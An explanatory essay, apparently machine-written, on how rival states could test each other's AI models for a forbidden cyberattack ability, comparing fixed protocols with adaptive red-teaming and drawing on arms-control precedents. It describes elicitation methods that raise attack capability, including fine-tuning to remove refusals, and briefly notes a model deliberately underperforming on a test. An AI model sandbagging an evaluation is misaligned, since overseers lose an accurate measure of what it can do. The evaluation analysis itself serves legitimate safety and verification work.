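# Fixed or Adaptive: How Rival States Could Test Each Other's AI Models Without Giving Away Their Methods

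## What a test between rival states has to settle

Mutual model testing is a proposed way for two governments to check that neither has built an AI model with abilities that both have agreed to forbid. Each state lets the other's experts run trials on its models, and the results determine whether a model may go into use. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors count missiles and measure their casings instead of taking the other side's word. AI models are harder to inspect because what a trial reveals depends on the tester's effort and skill, and a tester who tries hard may show the rival its best methods.

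### Why forbid an ability at all

Governments would find it easier to cap the computing power used to train a model, or to ban particular uses, than to test the model itself. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with a deal on AI. They treat a cap on computing power as a rough proxy for risk, and point out that testing the models measures progress more directly.

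Bans on use have prominent backers. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the UN Security Council in September 2026 to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build systems for governments to verify each other's commitments. But a state can break a ban on use in private. Scher and Thiergart think that intelligence services could spot some powerful models from their economic or military effects, but they say cyber operations may be difficult to detect, so the first sign of a violation might be the attack itself. A ban on the ability lets inspectors check a model for it before anyone uses the model.

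A capability that an agreement forbids or restricts is a *red line*. Autonomous cyberattack is an obvious candidate. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recounts how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models, in July 2026. A state that gives up the ability to carry out such attacks probably also gives up much of its ability to defend against them, because defenders need much of what attackers need. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, whose safeguards blocked the requests, and had then turned to an open model from China.

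### States A and B

In a hypothetical case, states A and B sign an agreement with a red line on autonomous cyberattack. It defines this as breaking into a defended company network and taking over its central server with no human help. Each state may test the other's most advanced models before they go into use.

A tests B's model first, and they swap roles next month. The state running the test is the *tester*, and the state whose model is under test is the *host*. The two sides have built ten practice networks that are cut off from the internet. B keeps its model on its own computers, and A's team works from a room in B's data centre.

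The agreement also needs a *trigger*, the test result that both sides will treat as showing that a model has reached the red line. A and B set it at three networks out of ten, so if B's model takes over three or more, B has to keep it out of use. The red line describes what the two states fear, and B's model could be well over it even if A's team gets the model to take over only two networks.

### Drawing a capability out

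A model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, which training sets. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights what the model can do. Its developers don't necessarily know either, because training on vast amounts of text and practice tasks gives a model abilities that no one planned. People find out by giving the model tasks, and how well it does depends on how they ask, what they let it use and how many times they let it try.

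*Elicitation* is everything done after training to get a model to show what it can do. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, calls the work part science and part craft, and warns that current methods often carry over poorly from one model or task to another. A's team starts with a one-line request to take over the first network, gets some general advice about passwords, and moves on to the main forms of elicitation, adding each to the last:

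- *Prompting* is the choice of words. The team asks the model to list the machines on the network, rank their weak points and work through them in order. The model writes a sensible plan and takes over nothing.
- *Tools* let the model act. The team gives it a command line, so that it can run a scan where before it could only describe one. It gets into a few machines, loses track of what it has tried, and never reaches a central server.
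- A *scaffold* is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. The team's scaffold feeds the result of every command back to the model and stores each password it finds. The model takes over one network.
- *Repeated attempts* mean running the same task many times and counting the best run. Fifty tries at each network bring the score to two.
- *Fine-tuning* is further training on a small, chosen set of examples, which changes the weights. The team trains a copy of the model on a few hundred records of successful break-ins. The score rises to five.

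The scores are made up, but the pattern is realistic. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. With a trigger of three, B's model passes if A's team stops after the fourth item on the list but fails if the team continues to the fifth.

The institute's list of techniques includes the first four, as well as setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work, but it omits fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart count fine-tuning among the kinds of access that an effective evaluation may need. One reason to include it is that developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests. Testers can't judge a model's ability from a refusal, but a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

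B has a fair complaint. A fine-tuned the model on hundreds of break-ins, so perhaps A taught it to attack and then blamed B for the result. Whether the complaint succeeds depends on whose efforts the test is supposed to predict. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ widely in technical skill, knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford. A casual user with a paid account will not fine-tune the model, but an agreement between rival states has to plan for a *determined adversary*, meaning a skilled, well-resourced actor who keeps trying new methods on a model. For A, the most likely one is B's own cyber command, which would have the weights, months of time and plenty of break-ins on file. A is right to include fine-tuning in the test if B's officers could later do the same.

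The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more capable or persistent user could. Scher and Thiergart give several reasons to expect one. Evaluators may lack resources or access, and they may not know of techniques that others will find later. The developer may also deliberately hold the model back, or the model may itself deliberately underperform. Sabotage by the developer is a remote worry between friendly parties, but it is a greater concern here because B wants its model to pass.

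### What each side hides

Scher and Thiergart say a test between states can work only if the evaluators are testing the right model, both parties can protect their sensitive information, and the evaluation measures what it is meant to measure.

B most needs to protect the model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model out of B's sight and train the safeguards out of it. B may also worry about the model's answers, because a developer can train its own model on the output of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this to American models in "malicious campaigns". China called the accusation groundless. Whoever is right, a host that fears distillation will want to limit how many questions a foreign team may ask and how many answers it may take home, and a test with fifty tries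 at each of ten networks produces many answers.

A has to protect its prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning data, and it guards the knowledge behind these methods even more closely. To build a realistic practice network, A has to know how a good intrusion works, and the people who know this best work for its intelligence services. Their most informative task might rely on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Once B has watched A use the flaw, B can patch its own systems or exploit the flaw elsewhere. In biology, similarly, a list of questions about making a pathogen shows the host which steps the tester thinks are hard. *Know-how transfer* is the host's gain in skill or information from seeing how the tester works, and its value varies greatly between methods.

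Hardware could protect some of this. A *secure enclave* runs agreed code on encrypted data, so that neither side sees the other's inputs. Scher and Thiergart consider the security problem nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, though they doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-funded state. Enclaves are better suited to a fixed list of questions, because both sides must approve the code before it runs. For fine-tuning, or a test that changes course halfway, the two sides would have to agree in advance what code A may run and what A may learn from it, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be complicated. For such work they suggest using inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust. They think securing evaluations involves a set of narrow technical problems, while making them effective is a long-term scientific problem.

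### Two designs and four claims

A and B could agree on a *frozen protocol*, meaning that they fix the tasks, elicitation methods, budgets and scoring rules before the test. Or they could allow *adaptive red-teaming*, open-ended testing in which A's team chooses its next method based on what the model has just done. The usual argument about which to choose consists of four claims, each of which needs checking.

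1. A fixed set of methods transfers no new know-how. B has seen the whole list before the test begins, so running it should teach B nothing about A's methods. But the list had to come from somewhere, and B may have learned a good deal while negotiating it.
2. A fixed set of methods underestimates what a determined adversary could draw out. This matters less if the gap is small, or if the two sides can estimate it and set the trigger lower to make up for it.
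3. Adaptive testing reveals techniques. In the invented case it plainly can, since the model runs on B's computers and B can record every prompt. How much A loses depends on whether B knew the technique already or would soon have found it.
4. Disclosure after use eases the conflict. Under this rule A reveals its methods only once it has run the test, which stops B from preparing the model for them. B still gets to read them in the end.

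### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to need such a test, have begun to talk about AI, but so far not in nearly this much detail. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

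Both governments confirmed a dialogue and an incident channel after the Washington summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify the channel's alert threshold or staffing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

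Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

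Public reports of these meetings mention no agreement for either government to test the other's models, and no case of either doing so, though a private arrangement might leave no public trace. The closest thing to an agreement is a line in Bessent's 10 November speech, in which he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list pre-release checks, EconoTimes found.

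If governments swapped best practices, each would still test its own models. Each would also have to share some know-how, and would be slowest to share the methods it values most. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, but warns that distrust between the governments could delay even those.

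## What a frozen protocol fixes and how rivals could agree on it

Under a frozen protocol, A and B have to settle the whole test before it starts. The protocol is frozen if a stranger could run the whole test from the written document without making any choice that affects the score. The test can still react to the model, provided the document spells out how. For example, the document can tell the tester to send a specified second prompt if the model refuses, but it can't leave the tester to decide what to do.

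### Why the document gets long

Governments that trust each other have already learned how much such a document has to cover. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of testing bodies from mostly allied governments, ran its first joint exercise in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same set of school maths problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore recorded a score of 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4.

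The teams swapped code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. A protocol that listed only prompts and tools would not have covered either cause. Rivals could easily have mistaken a gap like that for cheating, and the teams had to read each other's code to close it.

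A reading comprehension test produced a bigger gap, this time without anyone making a mistake. Britain's team measured a score of 73.3 out of 100, Singapore's 77.5 and America's 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time tuning its instructions, while the other two had kept theirs basic. The document also needs to specify the language of the prompts, since the model did better in English than in any other language the Americans tried. The network's second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

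The third exercise comes closest to A and B's problem. British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two collections of hacking puzzles. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. All the testers started from the same baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, and a *temperature* of 0.7, which sets how random the model's choices are. They then changed one setting at a time.

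Most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Two rewritten prompts lowered Model E's success rate on the easier collection from 67.5 per cent to about 62. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, both models worked around this, for example by starting Python from the command line. But on the easier puzzles Model E then used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many, so removing the tool could have made them fail under a tight token limit.

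So the pilot's lesson, that small differences can have a large effect, is true only of some differences. But the third exercise covered just two models and a handful of variations. In its summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, the UK's AI Security Institute cautions that bigger changes might matter more, and that a low token limit could hold back a more capable model. Nobody can say in advance which settings will be harmless, so rivals would be wise to write them all down.

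### A sample protocol

A and B's protocol might read like this, with the details in annexes:

1. B supplies the version of the model that it intends to release. Both sides record a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The model attacks the ten practice networks in the order given in Annex A.
3. The operator sends the opening prompt in Annex B, in English. If the model refuses, the operator sends the second prompt, and after that nothing.
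4. The model works through the scaffold in Annex C, which returns the output of every command and stores any passwords. It has a command line and Python.
5. The model gets fifty attempts at each network and up to 5 million tokens per attempt. The operator first tries three temperatures on two spare networks and keeps the one that works best.
6. Before the test, the operator fine-tunes a copy of the model on the 200 break-in records in Annex D, using the settings listed there. The test uses this copy, and B deletes it afterwards.
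7. An attempt succeeds if the model reads out a secret code stored on the network's central server. One success in fifty counts as taking over the network.
8. If a practice machine breaks down, the operator repairs it and repeats the attempt.
9. Three networks or more set off the trigger.
10. Either side may demand one full rerun within thirty days. The average of the two counts then decides.

The eighth rule may look fussy, but in the third exercise the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the puzzles they failed. The fifth rule fixes a way of choosing the temperature instead of the temperature itself. One of the two models in that exercise did worse as the temperature rose and the other hardly changed, so a single number would have favoured one of them. (Seah and colleagues name Model E as the sensitive one and UK AISI names Model F, a mix-up that would matter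 a great deal in a treaty.)

### Fixing only part of the test

A and B could fix less than this. If they agree only on the ten networks, A chooses its own prompts and scaffold, so the score depends partly on A's skill, as it did with the reading questions. If they agree only on a budget, say two weeks and a billion tokens, B knows the most output A can take away but not what A will try. Both arrangements are adaptive red-teaming with some limits.

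They could also fix how much effort the tester has to make. Despite its name, the AI Security Institute's structured protocol is mostly a checklist of this kind for the institute's own researchers. They have to set a baseline, run a pilot study, choose a type of analysis, keep training data out of the test and report failures along with successes in a common format. They also have to correct glaring faults, check that the model is using its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. The institute treats the more creative side of elicitation as a set of evolving norms, which a working group maintains.

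Two teams could follow that checklist and still use quite different methods. Colleagues can accept this because they trust each other's accounts of how hard they tried. B would find it harder to accept, because a rule about effort sets a minimum for what A must do, but B is worried about how much more A might do. An instruction to exhaust every useful prompting technique would allow A to do nearly anything.

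### How A and B would choose the methods

Each delegation arrives knowing more methods than it is willing to show. A leaves out the software flaw that only its intelligence service knows about, the cleverest parts of its scaffold, and the few hundred break-in records that took B's model from two networks to five. It offers 200 published records for Annex D instead. B makes similar cuts. The agreed protocol contains mostly what both sides already know, plus a few things that one side knows and doesn't mind giving away.

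Because the two sides swap roles next month, any method A proposes for B's model will also run on A's. A government whose model is close to the red line therefore has a reason to argue for a weaker test. If both models are close, they may readily agree on a protocol that neither model would fail.

Sometimes a state does gain by showing its rival something useful. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the lock was simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A is much less likely to share a method for getting a model to break into networks, since B could use it to attack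 A.

Bucknall and colleagues also make the best general case for the frozen protocol. They compare four areas of technical cooperation and judge writing shared protocols and research on verification to be the two less risky ones. They argue that a protocol turns existing knowledge into a standard. If both parties already know the material, writing it down gives neither of them much of an advantage and needn't expose any secrets.

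That's right, but it's nearly true by definition, and it covers only the part of the list that both sides knew. The same paper rates cooperation on evaluations as harder, because techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve the model. Its example is the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a few words in a prompt and is now in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states avoid sensitive subjects and cooperate on the rest. A test for autonomous cyberattack can't avoid a sensitive subject, so A and B's protocol is a sensitive evaluation even though it takes the form of a shared standard. It's low-risk only while the annexes are limited to common knowledge, and even then negotiating them may reveal something.

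Self-interest could also distort the bargaining. A delegation might push for practice networks that suit its own model's weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests, though they add that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

A frozen protocol would be easier to agree on if both countries already tested models at home with fixed lists of questions. The evidence that China does so is incomplete. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think-tank under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since 2024. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in scheduled rounds and issues certificates. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from three firms and graded two of them high-risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches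 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has also tested how well models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers. It is unclear from ChinAI's account whether CAICT reuses a fixed bank of questions or writes new ones for each round. In an interview that ChinAI links to, the law professor Zhang Linghan explains that Chinese rules for the most advanced models don't require regular red-teaming. A Chinese delegation would probably find a scheduled test with set categories and grades familiar, but that doesn't show it would accept a frozen list of attack methods.

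### What the two sides get in return

A frozen protocol lets both sides face the same test. If A fails B's model at three networks, B can run the identical test on A's model next month, and neither can complain that the other had better hackers. B can also rehearse. It can run the protocol privately before A arrives and fix or withdraw a model that would fail, which spares everyone a diplomatic row. (It also lets B prepare the model for the exam, a weakness that any published test shares.)

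The two sides can also settle some disputes by running the test again. If B suspects that A's operator slipped in an extra prompt, a rerun while B watches should settle the question. Reruns are less useful when the score is close, because the model's choices are partly random. Seah and colleagues found that Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but not on others.

Suppose B's model has a 2 per cent chance of taking over a particular network on each attempt. The chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent. Two honest runs of the same protocol will therefore give different results for that network 46 per cent of the time ($2 \times 0.64 \times 0.36$). If two or three networks are like this, the model could easily score two in one run and four in the next. The sample protocol needs its tenth rule for this reason, and A and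 B should agree on that rule before either knows who will want the rerun.

### Cameras that both sides have approved

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 is a well-known arms control case in which rivals fixed the instrument in advance. It lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs. The United States and Russia both used it for nearly two decades before leaving in 2020 and 2021, respectively. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, since the openness that proves a state's compliance may also make it less safe. Open Skies manages this trade-off by restricting the cameras the aircraft may carry.

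Members may use only certified sensors, which can show details as small as 30 centimetres. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that commercial satellites already show slightly finer detail. The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice and submits a flight plan. The host may propose changes for safety but may not close off territory for any other reason. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the host may inspect the aircraft before take-off to check that it carries only the agreed sensors. Alternatively, the host may insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Both states get the pictures afterwards, according to BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin.

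The treaty fixes the camera but lets the visiting state choose the route. A and B could copy this by freezing the prompts, scaffold and budget but letting A choose ten networks from a pool of several hundred shortly before the test. B would know every method but couldn't train its model on the exact tasks.

The comparison fails because a scaffold and a set of prompts have no equivalent of a camera's resolution. Everyone knows what a camera with 30-centimetre resolution will miss, and a tank is the same size whoever photographs it. If B's model takes over two networks, A has no such figure for how much of the model's ability the agreed methods missed.

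### Two bombs and a cable

A second precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, involved a more delicate measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1974 to ban underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. For years neither country ratified it, and the two argued over how to measure each other's explosions.

The American government relied on distant earthquake sensors. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) reports that these were accurate to about a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton blast might register as anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. The Reagan administration preferred a system called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and the pulses come back sooner. Engineers calculate the wave's speed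 from the timing of the pulses, and the size of the explosion from that speed. The Soviet side preferred earthquake sensors, which didn't require dozens of Americans at its test site.

At their summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, which would try both methods on one explosion in each country. Twenty experts from each side toured the other's test site the next month. The agreement on how to run the two explosions filled 105 single-spaced pages.

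The negotiators also had to decide what would count as a bomb's true yield. The Soviet Union had suggested that each country bring its own bomb to the other's site, so that the visitors would know the yield from the design. In the end each country exploded its own bomb at its own site, and the two sides agreed to accept the reading from the cable in the same hole as the bomb.

The American bomb went off in Nevada on 17 August 1988. Press reports that Lamb cites put its expected size at about 140 kilotons, and American earthquake data agreed. But one American cable reading came out slightly above 150 and the other slightly above 160. Lamb calculates that if CORRTEX was as accurate as the State Department claimed, a 140-kiloton bomb would produce two readings that high only about once in 300 times. America's own measurements therefore put the bomb over the treaty limit under the rule both sides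 had accepted. A frozen protocol can mislead A and B in the same way, because a result they have agreed to accept can still be wrong.

The diplomacy still worked. The Soviet explosion followed in September, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with the treaty's ratification in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to get to know American physicists mattered more than any of the procedures, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Before committing to a protocol, A and B could hold their own trial by testing one retired model from each side with both sides' preferred methods.

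The verification rules that came into force with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990 contain two safeguards that a model test could borrow. The visitors could bring two identical sets of measuring equipment. The host chose one for the test and kept the other for up to thirty days to inspect it. A could likewise hand over two sealed copies of the scaffold, and B could open one and run the other. The rules also required a device on each cable to block any signal unrelated to the size of the explosion. The cables could pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, which Lamb says would reveal sensitive details of its design.

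These safeguards mainly protected the country with the bomb. The visitors had much less to hide. In a statement on the day of the Nevada test, the White House said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Washington could let Soviet engineers study the equipment for a month because it wanted them to understand it. A would happily allow the same study of a published scaffold, but not of its best one.

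Measuring an explosion was also easier, because an explosion has a definite size and both countries could check the cable's reading against earthquake sensors. A and B have no second instrument for checking whether a score of two networks is close to what the model can really do.

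## Why a fixed set of methods gives only a lower bound

Even without a second instrument, A and B know which way a score of two networks could be wrong. Measurement mistakes aside, a fixed list of methods can understate what a determined adversary would get out of the model but can't overstate it. The direction of the error follows from arithmetic, but only experiments can show its size, and published results range from almost nothing to a factor of seven.

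### The argument in full

Here a *method* means a complete recipe, with its prompts, tools, scaffold, training data and budget. The argument goes like this:

1. What an adversary can draw out of a model is the best score that any method open to it would produce.
2. The protocol's score is the best that any method on the agreed list produces.
3. Every method on the list is also open to the adversary.
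4. So the protocol's score can't be higher than the adversary's.

The tallest person in one room can't be taller than the tallest person in the building. In symbols, let $M$ be all the methods open to B's cyber command, $F$ the methods in the frozen protocol, and $s(m)$ the number of networks that the model takes over with method $m$. Because $F$ lies inside $M$,

$$\max_{m \in F} s(m) \le \max_{m \in M} s(m).$$

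The elicitation gap is the right-hand side minus the left.

The third premise is the most likely to fail. It holds for B's cyber command, which can repeat anything A's team did, but not for a casual user who can't fine-tune the model, so the protocol may well overstate what that user could do.

Measurement error can also push a score above the model's true ability. The model might get lucky, or A's 200 break-in records might resemble the ten practice networks. Fine-tuning on those records would then teach the model about the practice networks but little about attacking others. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tells evaluators to keep solutions to the test tasks out of the training data and to watch for this kind of overfitting. Deliberate underperformance doesn't weaken the argument, since it only lowers the protocol's score further.

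The gap is zero if one of the adversary's best methods is on the list. It's also zero if the model takes over none of the ten networks with any method, or all ten with every method. The gap is large when the best methods are off the list and score much higher than those on it. In A's first trial, fine-tuning on its own records raised the score from two networks to five, so a protocol without those records would have had a gap of at least three.

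For the agreement, a gap matters when the trigger $T$ falls inside it:

$$\max_{m \in F} s(m) < T \le \max_{m \in M} s(m).$$

A and B therefore learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If the model takes over four networks with the agreed methods, B's cyber command can take over at least four. If the model takes over two, the command might be able to take over two or nine. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI companies, arguing that they should publish their own test results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions. A and B could likewise record the second result as "at least two networks with these methods".

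The best score A's team gets from adaptive red-teaming is also only a lower bound, because the team can't try everything. The case against freezing the methods therefore has to be that the frozen bound is much lower than the adaptive one, which can't be shown by arithmetic.

### Ten attempts or two hundred

The number of attempts is the easiest part of a method to put numbers on. Take again a network that B's model has a 2 per cent chance of taking over on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

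$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With ten attempts that comes to 18 per cent, and with 200 to 98 per cent. Harder networks follow the same pattern but need more attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

The sample protocol allows fifty attempts at each of ten networks. Suppose the model has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking over a network on each attempt. On average it will take over about two networks, and it will stay under the trigger of three about 61 per cent of the time. If B's cyber command uses the same model, prompts and scaffold but makes a thousand attempts at each network, it will almost certainly take over at least nine.

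The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and real failures often have a common cause. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts across a hundred networks might have a small chance against each, or it might beat two of them every time and the other 98 never. In the second case, repeated attempts on the same network don't help. Dependence can also help an attacker, who can study failed attempts to improve the next one.

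The adversary must also be able to recognise success. Hackers usually know when they control a server, but someone with 200 different recipes for a pathogen can't tell which of them works without testing them in a laboratory.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters by letting six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit repeated answers to the same question. In one condition the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and on a test of command-line work, feedback made no statistically significant difference. The models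 revised their answers within one long run, so the attempts weren't independent, but the result suggests that the simple formula overstates how well an adversary who can't check the answers would do.

A company that notices the first fifty attempts to break into its live network may well block the rest. A state could partly avoid this by practising on a copy of the network.

### Longer attempts

An adversary can also let each attempt run longer. The sample protocol stops an attempt at 5 million tokens, but in March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests of hacking ability with much larger limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number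 of percentage points to the success rate.

Such runs cost about 10 dollars on average at the 50-million limit, and none cost more than 60. At that average, a thousand attempts at each of ten networks would cost about 100,000 dollars, a small sum for a cyber command.

AISI also expresses these results as a *time horizon*, which here means the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the best models AISI tested, its *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The factor of seven comes from changing only the token budget.

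The test closest to A and B's red line is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so none would have finished under A and B's rule of 5 million.

All this seems to contradict the third joint exercise between national testing institutes, where a higher token limit hardly helped. But that was a single doubling, and AISI went up by a factor of twenty with stronger models. A rival looking for a reason to keep the budget low could cite the exercise quite honestly and still be wrong about the best models. (Newer models also gain more from a large budget, so the gap under a fixed limit tends to grow.)

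In other fields the extra tokens buy less. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests typically use with far larger ones:

| Test | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
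| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two averages have a wide spread, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those two tests by about a quarter. HealthBench is the real exception, since more than six hundred times the usual budget made almost no difference there.

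AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak. If that's right, a red line on cyberattacks is close to the worst case for a fixed budget, and a red line on giving medical or biological advice might be much easier to test with one.

Even in hacking, the gains eventually run out. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau when it tested seven models on simulated networks. But in the later data that McFadyen and colleagues use, two of the five models tested on The Last Ones leveled off before 100 million tokens. The oldest model had apparently reached the limit of its ability, and the newest was already completing most of the steps. In both cases a higher token limit would have added little, which is also how the gap closes in theory.

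### Counting in training compute

Comparing a better prompt with a better scaffold is harder than comparing two budgets, especially when researchers have tried them on different tasks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a method. If a model trained with compute $C$ does as well with the method as a model trained with compute $C'$ does without it, the gain is $C'/C$.

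One example is Toolformer, a fairly small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had been trained with about 20 times as much compute. On those tests, the gain from learning to use tools was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The AI Security Institute's figure of five to twenty times is in the same range. Fine-tuning a model to use a method typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, so almost anyone with the weights could afford it.

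Combining methods can produce much larger gains than using one alone. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of more than 67 on maths tests. When the model also answered each question many times and the most common answer was used, the gain on two maths tests exceeded 2,000. A protocol that lists both methods but tests them one at a time might therefore miss most of what they achieve together.

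Davidson and colleagues based these figures entirely on other people's published results. They could often estimate only a minimum, and they say they aren't very confident in any single estimate. The gains also vary enormously with the task. For training a model on human feedback, the gain was a factor of more than 3,900 on following instructions, but there was no gain on many other language tests.

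A bigger problem with using them here is that a compute-equivalent gain compares a model with a method to the same model without it, often when the model has had no other help. A and B's protocol already includes a scaffold, tools, fine-tuning and fifty attempts. A needs to know how much a skilled adversary would add on top of those, and the first few improvements to a model are probably the easiest.

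METR (2024) came closer to measuring that. It built agents on several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested them on a mix of moderately easy tasks, and separated the effects of OpenAI's work after training from those of its own. OpenAI's work raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to the prompts and tools produced smaller gains that weren't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has fine-tuned a model competently, outsiders may struggle to make it dramatically more dangerous.

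That's the best evidence for a small gap, but it comes from modest efforts on models that are now very old. METR also notes that its tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which would exaggerate some of the effects it measured. A gain too small to show up in a short experiment could still raise the number of networks from two to three.

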